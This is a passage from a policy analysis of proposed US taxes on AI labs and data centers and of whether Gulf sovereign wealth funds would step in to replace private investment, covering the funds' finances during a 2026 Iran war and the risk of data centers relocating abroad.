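Senator Ron Wyden, the Finance Committee's senior Democrat, published a broader plan in August. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026) would tax the revenue of American data centers at a "low single-digit rate". The operator would pay, even if another company owned the building. Small local operators would be exempt, and most companies would owe less if some of their equipment dated from before 2024.

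Some companies run data centers for their own use and receive no rent to tax, so the government would estimate their revenue as the data center's costs plus a profit margin. The same estimate would set the minimum taxable revenue for any site that sold more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly spend that much, so their landlords could not avoid the tax by charging artificially low rent.

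A small tax on revenue can take a large part of profit. Michel (2026), in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*, considers a $1 billion data center with revenue of $220 million and a 15 percent profit margin. A 3 percent tax would cost it $6.6 million, or 20 percent of its $33 million profit. Michel, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, calculates that this would raise the data center's total local, state and federal taxes from 80 to 100 percent of profit in Santa Clara County, California, but only from 24 to 44 percent in Charlotte, North Carolina. The calculation leaves out any increase in the rent the data center charges. Where data centers are scarce, operators could probably pass much of the tax on to the labs.

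If lenders supplied three quarters of the cost of Michel's data center and the $33 million is what remains after interest, Wyden's tax lowers the owners' yearly return on their $250 million investment by 2.6 percentage points. In the hurdle model, every investor's hurdle then rises by 2.6 points. A profit tax raises the taxable investor's hurdle by more points than the fund's, so Wyden's tax widens the gap between them less than a comparable profit tax would.

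Another part of Wyden's plan would affect Gulf funds more directly. Under the favorable rules for real estate investment trusts, a sovereign fund with a minority stake can receive rental income almost free of US tax. The plan would exclude rent from new data centers from those rules. In the model, this change raises company-level tax from about zero to 21 percent and the fund's hurdle from 9 percent to 11.4 percent. A taxable investor's hurdle rises from 12.5 percent to 15.8 percent, assuming the investor pays 20 percent on dividends with or without the trust rules. The fund would keep its Section 892 exemption but lose the arrangement in which that exemption is most valuable.

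The plan would also end full expensing and other incentives for new data centers. Draft legislation that Wyden released in October would also take away research credits, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The complete package would therefore discourage much more investment than Warner's bill.

A smaller proposal from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. A 1-gigawatt site that ran at full power all year would owe about $88 million. If the site cost $26 billion, the estimated cost per gigawatt at Abilene, and lenders supplied three quarters of that, the tax would lower the owners' yearly return by about 1.3 percentage points.

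### The House token tax

In August, Representative Greg Casar and two other Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, and labs already count them to bill customers. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that a large AI company would pay the higher of 2 percent of the value of its tokens and 3 percent of its AI revenue. Those rates would apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less and increase as unemployment rises above that level.

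For a lab that sells nearly all its tokens, their value should be close to its revenue, so the 3 percent tax would usually be higher. The token tax might apply instead to a lab that gave away a lot of usage, depending on how the government valued free tokens.

Unlike a tax on profit, a 3 percent tax on revenue would cost the labs money now. Suppose a lab has revenue of $20 billion and spends $25 billion. It has to raise $5 billion from outside, and the tax increases that by $600 million. While investors remain eager, the lab can raise the extra money by selling slightly more stock to any of them. But the tax continues after the lab becomes profitable, so it also lowers the return those investors expect. If they have put $100 billion into a lab that eventually has revenue of $50 billion a year, the tax costs $1.5 billion a year, or 1.5 percentage points of return. The table's 17.3 and 12.9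 percent are based on this figure.

Doubling the rate during a period of high unemployment would subtract another 1.5 points. Investors can't predict such an increase, and it might come just when AI was replacing many workers and the labs' revenue was growing fastest, so they might demand a higher return than the starting rate alone would justify. Gulf funds would face the same uncertainty.

Osmonbekov reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models. In the economic model, this tax would have the same effect as the bill's starting tax rate on revenue.

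### Windfall-profit taxes

Several people have proposed taxing AI companies' windfall profits, but they have not agreed on a rate or a definition. Gordon and Patel argue in the Tax Policy Center article *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it. They add that such profits are hard to capture and that much of the revenue may be years away.

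The threshold determines whether the tax falls only on windfalls. Suppose the government takes half of any return above 16 percent before other taxes. A taxable investor needs a return of 15.8 percent, so the tax doesn't affect the decision to invest. If the threshold is 10 percent, the same investor needs 21.6 percent. The fund's required return rises much less, from 11.4 to 12.8 percent, because little of it is above the threshold. The gap between the two required returns doubles, from 4.4 percentage points to almost 9. Among the company-level taxes in the table, only Sanders's tax on shares widens the gap as much. A government that set the threshold too low could drive out taxable owners while leaving many projects attractive to Gulf funds.

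Failed investments create a similar problem. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into each of two labs. One makes a profit of $90 million and the other loses $50 million, so the investor earns $40 million on $200 million, or 20 percent. A tax of 30 percent on the successful lab's profit above $20 million takes $21 million. This cuts the investor's return to 9.5 percent, below the 10 percent minimum, even though only the lab with the apparent windfall paid the tax. MGX faces the same problem because it owns shares in three competing labs, some of which may fail. The government could reduce the problem by letting investors or companies set losses against windfalls, but relief for companies would usually not help because the losing lab is usually a separate company with no windfall of its own.

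### Sanders's tax paid in shares

In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies. A company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares, enough to give the Treasury 50 percent of every class of stock. A company with 100 shares would therefore have to issue another 100, as the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains.

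Every existing owner's percentage would fall by half. If MGX owns about 2 percent of Anthropic, its stake would fall to about 1 percent. The value of that stake would fall from $26 billion at the first day's close to about $13 billion if the company's total value stayed the same. Amazon's stake would fall from 14.6 percent to 7.3 percent. Section 892 would not protect a Gulf fund, because the company pays the tax. If a company underpaid, the penalty would raise the Treasury's holding to 60 percent, and MGX's stake would fall from 2 percent to 0.8 percent.

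The first payment takes no cash from the lab. It does not by itself lower the return on the next dollar of investment, since new investors would pay less per share. But the bill also taxes shares the company issues later, including those it gives to staff. For each new share sold to an investor, the Treasury gets another one free. If the company with 200 shares sold 20 more, the Treasury would also receive 20, bringing the total to 240. The original owners would hold 41.7 percent, the new investor 8.3 percent, and the Treasury 50 percent.

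That rule would make new shares a very expensive way to pay for construction. Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion after the first payment, half owned by the Treasury and half by private owners. It sells $10 billion of new shares and spends the money on a data center worth $10 billion, so the lab is now worth $110 billion. The Treasury's half is worth $55 billion and the new investor's shares $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $45 billion, a loss of $5 billion. To leave them no worse off, the data center would have to be worth $20 billion, twice what it cost. The hurdles therefore double, to 31.6 percent for the taxable investor and 22.8 percent for the sovereign fund.

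The lab could avoid this by borrowing or spending its own profits instead of issuing new shares. But a young lab may have no profits and trouble borrowing, and Gulf funds have mostly financed the labs by buying new shares. The funds could lend instead, at some risk to their tax exemption under the proposed IRS rules. The bill also covers data-center companies, so it would affect equity investments in developers such as Aligned.

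The bill's ownership rules might do more than the tax to keep Gulf funds out. An AI company would have 90 days to separate from other businesses, and no entity "engaged in any business other than" AI could hold it. Amazon and Google would apparently have to sell their 28 percent of Anthropic, a stake worth about $360 billion at the close of the first day of trading. A broad reading of the rule could also exclude an investment firm like MGX, which owns companies in other industries. Even if MGX could stay, its $49 billion fund could buy only a fraction of those shares, and the money would go to Amazon and Google rather than Anthropic.

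A government commission would vote the Treasury's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare or public safety above profit. The American Action Forum objects that the directors would put political aims ahead of the company's interests. If so, all private owners would expect lower returns, and a Gulf government would have less chance of influencing a company half owned by the United States. Sanders's supporters want that public control, and his office estimates that the Treasury's shares would be worth $7 trillion. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

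### Taxing all capital income instead

Gordon and Patel would rather strengthen taxes on capital income in general than single out AI. They mention higher corporate and capital gains rates, an end to the rule that lets gains escape tax at death, and taxes on wealth. They argue that a tax on AI alone would either slow its use and so raise little money, or raise money without slowing its use much.

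In the model, a higher capital gains rate on every asset lowers k along with the return on AI, so the taxable investor's hurdle stays at 15.8 percent. Some people might save less, but the tax would give them no special reason to sell AI shares to Gulf funds, or the funds to buy them. A higher corporate rate is less neutral, because private investors and Gulf funds alike can invest in companies outside the United States that don't pay it. A Gulf fund that moved its money abroad would add to the shortfall.

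## How much Gulf money there is and how patient it is

Some taxes would give Gulf funds a reason to buy what private investors no longer wanted, but the funds would also need the cash. According to Semafor, the largest funds in Kuwait, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE hold about $5 trillion. That is more than four times Anthropic's value when it listed, but most of it is already in other assets. The amount the funds invest each year is a better guide to how much they could quickly put into AI, and it is a small fraction of what they own.

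### Holdings and yearly investment

Patterson's *Disappearing Gulf Capital* puts Gulf sovereign wealth at $4 trillion to $6 trillion. Arab Center Washington DC's *Protection or Vulnerability?* puts it at roughly $6 trillion, with about $2 trillion of that in the United States. The funds have grown fast. A speaker on the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Gulf Still the Capital of Capital?* put their assets at around $3 trillion in 2021.

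In the first half of 2026, Gulf funds made 108 investments worth $53.9 billion, or about $500 million each. At that size, replacing $10 billion of private money would take about 20 deals. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) reports that Global SWF expects the year's total to reach $136 billion. To reach that, the funds would have to invest about $82 billion in the second half, about 50% more than in the first.

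That is plausible. Mubadala's total rose from $15.2 billion at midyear to $26.2 billion by early October. *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict* (Hancock, 2026) reports that L'imad, PIF and QIA were also planning to put roughly $24 billion into Paramount Skydance's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which the companies expected to complete between July and September. That one investment in a film and television company would make up 18 percent of the forecast.

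The totals for earlier years are uncertain. Global SWF (2026) counted $119 billion of investment by seven Gulf funds in 2025, up 43 percent from 2024. Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI* gives $126 billion, apparently from the same report. Martin calls 2026 the second-busiest year on record, but its $136 billion is more than either figure for 2025. Global SWF has probably revised an earlier total or changed which funds it counts.

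### Compared with what AI companies spend

Lautz and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that a few large American cloud companies will make $581 billion of capital investments in 2026. Nearly half of the Gulf funds' money has gone to the United States this year. Half of the funds' $136 billion is $68 billion, or about 12 percent of the cloud companies' estimated investment.

But most of the $68 billion goes to other industries. The largest Gulf investment in America in 2025 was PIF's $29 billion purchase of the video-game company Electronic Arts, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds ramp up US bets*. The AI portion depends heavily on how AI investment is defined. Global SWF counts only $21 billion that state-owned investors worldwide put into AI over six years. Gulf News reports $66 billion in 2025 alone, by a broader measure that adds "digitalisation". Mubadala accounted for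 $12.9 billion of that, KIA for $6 billion and QIA for $4 billion.

Those three funds' $22.9 billion was about a fifth of the $119 billion that the seven Gulf funds invested in 2025. If the same share of this year's American investment goes to AI and digital companies, those companies will receive about $13 billion. This is a rough guess, because it leaves out AI investments by PIF, ADIA and others but includes digital businesses that have little to do with AI.

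| Measure of Gulf money | Amount per year | Compared with $581 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All Gulf fund investment, 2026 forecast | $136 billion | 23% |
| Half of it, for the United States | $68 billion | 12% |
| Rough AI and digital portion of the US half | $13 billion | 2% |
| The same $13 billion, if it all went into data centers with debt | $43 billion | 7% |
| MGX's planned spending, at most | $10 billion | 2% |

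The fourth row uses the AI Infrastructure Partnership's planned ratio of debt to equity. MGX has its own row because Global SWF's list of seven funds doesn't include it. Some of MGX's money comes from Mubadala, though, and may already be counted in the rows above.

The cloud companies pay for much of their construction from their own profits, so Gulf money is a larger share of the outside capital that they and the labs raise than of their total spending. Patterson argues that with less Gulf capital these companies might have to borrow more, which already worries their shareholders. She cites Meta, whose shares fell more than 20 percent in a week after it announced a $30 billion debt issue in October 2025. The debt may not have been the only cause, because Meta had also just raised its spending plans.

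Anthropic alone has committed to spend more than the Gulf funds invest in a year. In a November 2026 securities filing, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals 18 percent of the largest Gulf funds' assets, or 13 years of their American investment at this year's rate. Anthropic expects to pay much of it from revenue over many years, so it won't need outside investors for the full amount.

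The funds could invest more than they usually do in a year by selling other assets. Moving 1 percent of their $5 trillion into AI would provide $50 billion, and selling shares in American banks to buy new shares in a lab would count fully toward the offset share. But a fund can make that move only a few times before AI becomes an uncomfortably large part of its portfolio. If a tax drove away $50 billion of private money a year for ten years, the funds would have to move a tenth of their wealth into AI to replace it.

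### MGX and its outside investors

MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to Quartz (2026), so its $49 billion first fund could last about five years.

Outside investors let Abu Dhabi back more projects with the same amount of its own money. If the emirate supplied half of the fund, each $1 billion it put in would yield $2 billion of equity, which could support nearly $7 billion of data centers at the AI Infrastructure Partnership's ratio. The actual split is not public. *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* (卜) cites a Bloomberg report that the investors include other regional sovereign funds, global pension funds and large institutions.

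That mix makes it hard to tell how much of MGX's spending would replace private money. Suppose MGX invests $10 billion after a tax, with $4 billion from American and European pension funds. Those pension funds could have bought AI shares directly, so their $4 billion is private money that reached the industry through Abu Dhabi. Another $2 billion might come from other Gulf funds, and an analyst who added MGX's spending to theirs would count it twice. Abu Dhabi's own contribution would be the remaining $4 billion.

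Outside investors have to be patient for a while, because investors in a fund of this kind normally commit their money for about ten years and can't withdraw it early. If a tax passed in 2027, MGX would still have whatever it hadn't spent of the $49 billion. But that commitment doesn't make these investors willing to accept a lower return for the sake of chips in Abu Dhabi.

Newer investors in private markets also tend to be cautious. S&P Global (2026) quotes a forecast that they will favor buyouts, investments alongside other funds, and purchases of existing stakes, because these offer more control and protection against losses. Buying an existing stake in a lab gives the lab no new cash, because the money goes to the seller.

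### The pledges of 2025

Gulf governments promised President Trump far larger sums than their funds invest. The UAE promised $1.4 trillion over ten years, or $140 billion a year, which is more than all the Gulf funds together are expected to invest worldwide in 2026. Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion over four years, or $150 billion a year, and the crown prince later spoke of raising the total to almost $1 trillion. QIA's chief executive said in May 2025 that the fund planned to invest another $500 billion in the United States over ten years, or $50 billion a year.

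Even without the Saudi increase, the three pledges total $340 billion a year. Semafor reports that the United States accounted for 59 percent of the seven funds' deals in 2025. If that means 59 percent by value, the funds invested about $70 billion there, which is roughly a fifth of the annual amount pledged and about the same as this year's $68 billion.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the governments, because their pledges include aircraft and weapons purchases and private companies' investments, none of which Global SWF counts. The totals are still hard to believe. PIF plans to keep 20 percent of its portfolio abroad, which would be $185 billion if it manages $925 billion, as Patterson says. The original Saudi pledge is more than three times that amount, and PIF's foreign portfolio isn't limited to the United States. Bloomberg put QIA's total assets at $524 billion in 2025, so its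 American plan would require the fund to grow enormously or move nearly everything it owns to the United States.

The pledges are therefore better evidence of political intentions than of the cash available for AI. The UAE's promise to match its own data centers with American ones is smaller and easier to check.

### What patience means for an investor

Calling a sovereign fund patient can mean that it holds investments for a long time or that it accepts lower returns. A fund that keeps its Anthropic shares for 20 years, but buys only if it expects 12.5 percent a year, won't buy more when a company-level tax cuts the expected return to 11 percent. To keep investing, it would need to accept a lower return than other investors do, and that difference is the strategic premium in the hurdle model.

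A long horizon can lower the return that a fund requires from an investment it can't easily sell. Suppose a private investor would accept 10 percent from publicly traded shares but wants 12 percent from a data center, because it might need its money back before the project ends. A sovereign fund that doesn't expect to need the money could accept 10 percent from both, two percentage points less than the private investor wants from the data center, without giving up any return for political reasons. It would lose that advantage if its government began to need cash.

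### Research on sovereign investors

*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015), the best-known study of how these funds affect companies, compared their purchases of shares in listed companies with similar purchases by private investors. A company's share price typically rose when a sovereign fund announced a stake, but by less than when a private investor did, and this difference is the discount in the title. In the three years after a sovereign fund bought a stake, the company's sales growth and return on assets also declined.

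The discount was larger when the fund took a seat on the company's board, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Bortolotti and his co-authors conclude that political influence harms companies. The three American labs give Gulf shareholders almost no formal influence, so the discount may be smaller for them. It could be larger for a data-center developer whose main owner is a Gulf fund.

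The study doesn't show that sovereign funds knowingly accept lower returns. The discount measures what other shareholders think of the new owner, and a fund may have expected the company to do well and been wrong. Still, a fund that keeps buying stakes in companies that then perform poorly either is bad at picking companies or wants something besides profit.

*The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar, 2013) gives a reason to doubt that Gulf funds would step in after a tax. It found that sovereign funds making direct private-equity investments were more likely to invest abroad when foreign share prices were high, and at home when domestic prices were high. They also invested at home much more often when politicians helped run them.

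A tax on AI profits would push AI share prices down. If Gulf funds behave like those in that study, they would buy fewer AI shares just when the labs needed them to buy more. The Gulf funds made most of their AI investments so far while valuations were rising quickly, which fits this pattern. But the study is more than a decade old, and the Gulf funds have since hired many more professional investors.

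### How the funds behaved in 2008, 2017 and 2020

The closest precedent for a gap that Gulf funds might fill is the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, when American banks needed capital that many private investors were afraid to provide. ADIA invested $7.5 billion in Citigroup in November 2007, and KIA invested $3 billion in the bank in January 2008.

The money was expensive for Citigroup, which paid ADIA 11 percent a year on securities until they converted into shares. The conversion price was above $31, and by late 2009 the shares traded below $4. ADIA tried to cancel the deal through arbitration and failed. KIA sold its stake in December 2009 for $4.1 billion, a profit of $1.1 billion after less than two years. Neither fund acted as if it would accept a poor return in exchange for influence in New York.

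The banks attracted Gulf money because they were willing to pay so much for it. An investor-level tax might attract tax-exempt funds in a similar way, but Citigroup's case gives little reason to expect Gulf money after a company-level tax.

The same crisis also created a need for money at home. Oil prices collapsed, and Patterson recalls that real-estate projects in Dubai needed support from the UAE's central bank.

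PIF put $45 billion into SoftBank's first Vision Fund and Mubadala put in $15 billion, together about two thirds of the fund. To protect themselves, they arranged for more than half of their investment to pay 7 percent a year before ordinary investors received anything. SoftBank's two Vision Funds lost about $27 billion in the year to March 2022, after investors turned against unprofitable technology companies. Fortune (2026) concludes that some of the early criticism of the Gulf funds' technology investments was warranted.

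PIF and Mubadala kept their money in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, as their contracts required, but put none into the second when it launched in 2019, so SoftBank had to rely on its own money. Both funds remained willing to invest in risky technology, since Abu Dhabi and Saudi companies were buying shares in AI labs a few years later. A lab that disappointed the funds might lose their support even if they still believed in AI.

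PIF invested opportunistically in 2020, buying shares in large American companies such as Boeing and Facebook when the market crashed during the pandemic and selling many of them within months as prices recovered. Diego López of Global SWF expects some funds to look for similar bargains during the Iran war and told Semafor that Mubadala was well placed to do so. A fund investing this way would buy AI shares after a tax if it thought prices had fallen too far, and it would want a high return.

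### The Iran war and the budgets

The 2026 war has tested the funds' supply of cash more severely than any of these episodes. Iran attacked the Gulf states after American and Israeli strikes on Iran began around the end of February. By March 6, oil prices had risen 20 percent in a week, and Iranian attacks had stopped production at Saudi Aramco's largest domestic refinery and at Qatar's gas-export plants, according to Al Sayegh, Maccioni and colleagues. Higher prices normally bring the funds more money, but this time much of the oil and gas could not leave the Gulf.

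The effect on each government depends on geography. Saudi Arabia can pipe oil to the Red Sea. Semafor's *In the Iran war, the Gulf’s shock absorber is still oil* counts that pipeline and the sovereign funds among the region's main buffers. The UAE can pipe some of its oil to a port outside the Strait of Hormuz. Kuwait and Qatar depend on the strait, which helps explain why the World Bank expected their economies to shrink so much.

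The war has also created new costs. The consultancy Rystad Energy estimated in April that repairs to energy infrastructure alone would cost more than $25 billion, Patterson reports. Gulf officials put lost tourism income at up to $32 billion, according to Semafor. Arab Center Washington DC cites a United Nations estimate that total losses could approach $200 billion. It also cites a Gulf official who told Reuters that three states were reviewing how to use their funds to offset the losses.

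A loss of $200 billion would be 4 percent of the $5 trillion the funds hold, but almost three times the $68 billion they may invest in the United States this year. Much of their wealth is in property, private companies and other assets they can't sell quickly. Patterson mentions reports that the US Treasury discussed supplying emergency dollars to some Gulf governments, since a government can be short of cash even when it owns hundreds of billions of dollars in foreign assets.

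Qatar has felt this most directly among the states that have invested in the labs. Its government is covering its 2026 deficit by borrowing and drawing on assets, according to an S&P assessment that Alhurra reports. S&P counts QIA's holdings among the liquid assets available to the government. Omani economist Yousef al-Houti told Alhurra that the war was gradually pushing some funds to take on roles beyond long-term investing.

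### The case that the money will keep coming

Despite all this, the funds kept investing. Hancock reports that the five biggest spenders put almost $26 billion into deals from March through May. Global SWF found that the average pace was higher than in the five years before the war. QIA was the only one to slow down, investing about $2 billion less per quarter, but it still bought more Anthropic shares in May.

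In Bloomberg's *Iran War Tests Wall Street Firms’ Addiction to Mideast Money* (2026), Camilla Languille, who runs Mubadala's private-equity portfolio, said "The strategy does not change". Mubadala's later figures show that its pace of investment rose over the summer, which supports her statement. Semafor reports that the fund aims to double in size within five to ten years.

Patterson, who is otherwise pessimistic, agrees that the Gulf won't run out of money to invest. The region usually earns more from exports than it spends on imports, and it has to invest the difference somewhere. The surplus should return once shipping is back to normal.

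The October forecast is better evidence than the deals signed in the spring. Large investments take months to negotiate, so funds had probably agreed to many of those deals before the war, while the forecast came after seven months of disruption. On August 30, the United States struck Iranian forces for the first time in more than a month, and Iran retaliated within hours. *Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that analysts expect a long conflict.

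Continued investment is also weak evidence of whether the funds would accept a lower return. The war reduced their governments' income but not the expected profits of American AI companies. A fund that bought Anthropic shares in May, when private investors were also eager to buy them, did not have to accept a lower return to do so.

### The case that it will go home

DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) warned in March that the war might lead Gulf states to spend more of their money closer to home. Saudi Arabia has since moved furthest in that direction. In April, PIF's governor announced that the fund would cut the foreign share of its portfolio from 30 percent to 20. For a $925 billion fund, that means reducing foreign holdings by about $92 billion. PIF could reach 20 percent without selling anything, but only if its domestic holdings grew enough to bring the whole fund to almost $1.4 trillion.

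Hancock also lists six areas of focus in PIF's new strategy: tourism and entertainment, urban development, advanced manufacturing, industry and logistics, clean energy, and the planned city of Neom. AI isn't one of them, although PIF still backs Humain. In the war's first three months, PIF invested $6.1 billion in foreign emerging markets and $2.43 billion in developed ones. ADIA also favored emerging markets, by about two to one. China received 17 percent of the Gulf funds' investment in the first half of the year, or about $9 billion.

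PIF had been selling American shares long before the war. EnterpriseAM reports that its listed US holdings peaked at $56.7 billion in 36 companies at the end of 2021 and fell to $12 billion in four companies by March 2026. Most of the decline therefore came from a change of plan rather than an emergency. AGSI also says the funds' domestic role began growing before the war. This is worse for the labs than a temporary sale because peace wouldn't reverse it.

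There are some signs that Abu Dhabi has been selling too. Headlines listed beside 卜's article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn include one from May about an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund selling billions of dollars of American shares. Another, from June, is about Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti funds putting billions into SpaceX's stock-market listing. If both are right, different Gulf funds were buying and selling American shares.

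According to TRENDS MENA, governments in need of money would probably sell listed shares first, because private companies and infrastructure are harder to sell. Analysts expect the funds to adjust gradually rather than sell in a rush. Now that Anthropic and SpaceX are listed, a Gulf government short of cash would probably sell its shares in them before its stakes in OpenAI or in data centers.

The two cases mostly describe different funds. PIF is shifting toward domestic investment, and QIA may have to help cover Qatar's deficit. In Abu Dhabi, by contrast, Mubadala has invested faster, and MGX has money from outside investors that doesn't depend on this year's oil exports. If a tax created a gap in AI funding soon, Abu Dhabi would probably be the only Gulf government able to fill much of it, so the Gulf's combined $5 trillion overstates how much money would be available.

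Worsening political relations could also cut that supply, as they did with Chinese money. Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from more than $55 billion in 2016 to about $3.8 billion in 2025, according to figures Patterson cites. The Gulf states took China's place as the main source of state capital. Patterson sees no replacement of equal size for them, because the funds of Japan, Norway and Singapore either invest differently or are smaller than the combined Gulf funds.

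## Consequences for tax design and the pace of AI development

The Gulf states can offer AI companies land, power and low taxes as well as money. A US tax on data centers could therefore move construction to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh instead of drawing Gulf money to Texas. If Gulf funds paid for those data centers with money they would otherwise have invested in America, the offset share would be negative.

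### Gulf and American tax rates

The UAE introduced a 9 percent corporate tax in 2023, and a general increase to 15 percent is unlikely, according to The National (2026). Large multinationals already pay 15 percent under a top-up tax, in force since January 2025, on groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million in two of the previous four years (UAE Ministry of Finance, *Ministry of Finance Announces Amendments to the Corporate Tax Law*, 2024). Any American company able to build a gigawatt campus would almost certainly meet that threshold.

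Saudi Arabia taxes a company according to who owns it. PwC's *Saudi Arabia* puts the rate at 20 percent of foreign owners' share of the profit. Saudi and other Gulf owners pay zakat, an Islamic levy, at 2.5 percent of their share of the company's net worth. In 2025, ORF Middle East's *GloBEal pressures for tax reforms* found no indication that the kingdom would adopt the 15 percent global minimum tax.

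| Country | Main tax on company profit | Large multinationals | Notable relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21% federal, plus state taxes in most states | Same rate | Full expensing of equipment |
| UAE | 9% | 15% | Research credit of 30% to 50% proposed in 2024 |
| Saudi Arabia | 20% on the foreign-owned part | No 15% minimum announced by 2025 | 0% for 30 years on qualifying income of regional headquarters |

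On $100 million of taxable profit, a large American company would owe $21 million in federal tax at home or $15 million in the UAE. But full expensing can cancel the American tax on a new data center that earns only the minimum acceptable return, so the UAE's lower rate matters mostly for very profitable data centers or for companies that can't use the American deductions. The Saudi headquarters scheme (EY, 2026) presumably does little for a company whose income comes from renting out chips.

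International rules now leave Gulf governments more room to compete on tax. The global minimum-tax agreement lets other countries collect the difference when a multinational pays less than 15 percent tax in one country. Since January 2026, American groups have been exempt from most of those rules, though they still owe a host country's own top-up tax, according to EY (2026). A Saudi tax break is therefore worth more to an American company than before, although the US minimum tax on foreign profits may take back part of the saving.

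The UAE could also return some of its 15 percent tax. Mondaq's *OECD Inclusive Framework reaches agreement on Pillar Two side-by-side package* describes an option that lets a country offer incentives worth up to 1 percent of the book value of a company's equipment and buildings. A new one-gigawatt data center would cost about $26 billion at Abilene's cost per gigawatt, so its incentive could be up to $260 million a year. If the data center made a profit of $2.6 billion a year, the full incentive would cut its tax from $390 million to $130 million, or 5 percent of profit. It is unclear whether the UAE will offer such an incentive.

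### Testing the relocation warning

Lautz and colleagues warn that Senator Warner's limit on deductions and Senator Wyden's tax on revenue could drive data centers overseas, because neither applies to data centers abroad. They add that other AI investment might follow, but they don't estimate how much would move. They expect Warner's bill to have a tiny effect on the economy even in the scenario where it affects the most investment, which suggests that his bill alone would not drive large amounts of investment overseas.

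At 3 percent, Wyden's tax would cost the $1 billion data center in Michel's example $6.6 million a year. Moving to the UAE would avoid that tax and save about $2 million more a year, because the profit tax would be 15 percent instead of 21. The total saving, about $8.6 million a year, is less than 1 percent of the data center's value. If war added one percentage point to the yearly chance of losing the whole data center, the expected loss would rise by $10 million a year, more than the tax saving.

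The company could save more without leaving the United States. By Michel's figures, choosing Charlotte over Santa Clara County would save it about $18 million a year, mostly in property and electricity taxes. A company that is very sensitive to tax therefore has many American locations to consider before moving abroad.

The warning is more convincing for data centers with thin profit margins. If the margin in Michel's example were 10 percent instead of 15, a 3 percent revenue tax would push total taxes above profit in four of the 12 American locations he examines. Operators that serve American customers could raise the rents they charge, since their domestic competitors would pay the tax too. But a lab that can train its models anywhere might compare the higher rent with the rent at a data center in Abu Dhabi.

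American companies also have stronger reasons than tax to look at the Gulf. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* stresses local opposition and a shortage of grid capacity in the United States. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and an Annenberg survey in which opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months. According to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, problems with American permits and power grids push compute abroad, and cheap energy attracts it to the Gulf. A one-year delay would cost Michel's data center $33 million in profit, as much as five years of Wyden's tax.

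### Why most data centers would stay

A company that wants to move needs chips at the new site. Anthropic would still need a license to send them to the UAE, and any company would need one to send them to Saudi Arabia.

The war is another deterrent to building data centers in the Gulf. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers damaged their structures and cut their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage. Reinforced buildings and air defenses are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. Oracle is still opening more data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, though it is wary of revealing where they are (Nagraj, *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia*, 2026). Some companies evidently think the demand justifies the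 risk even without a new American tax.

Distance matters more for some kinds of computing than for others. Light in an optical fiber takes about 55 milliseconds to cover the 11,000 kilometers from New York to Abu Dhabi, so a request and its reply need at least 110 milliseconds, and more in practice because real cables take longer routes. A user might notice that delay in a spoken conversation but not when a model takes ten minutes to write a report. Training is even less tied to a location because no customer is waiting for a reply.

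AI training is the work a tax could most easily push abroad, but a training site holds a lab's most valuable secrets. Brookings warns that spies could steal the model weights, and that a host government could gain lasting influence if much of America's AI industry came to depend on sites that are slow to replace. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommended building data centers with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but only with safeguards to keep either country from overtaking the United States in compute.

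On November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened to stop companies from moving abroad by promising "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers there (Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He gave no rate or start date and said he had not yet told his officials (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). The threat is hard to reconcile with his administration's support for the Abu Dhabi campus. The tax might also not apply to that campus, because G42 is building the data center that OpenAI will use. To reach OpenAI there, the tax would also have to cover companies that rent data centers abroad.

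The Gulf could absorb only part of the American AI industry. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) puts planned data-center projects in the region at $153 billion. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute this year alone, according to the Carnegie Endowment researchers Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. Companies that leave the United States may also choose countries outside the Gulf. LCRS Politica's *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* argues that Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway have abundant energy and are more reliable allies.

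Moving data centers to the UAE could bring some money back to America. Under the UAE's matching commitment, an extra gigawatt in Abu Dhabi should lead to an extra gigawatt in America, but the commitment is too vague to count on that.

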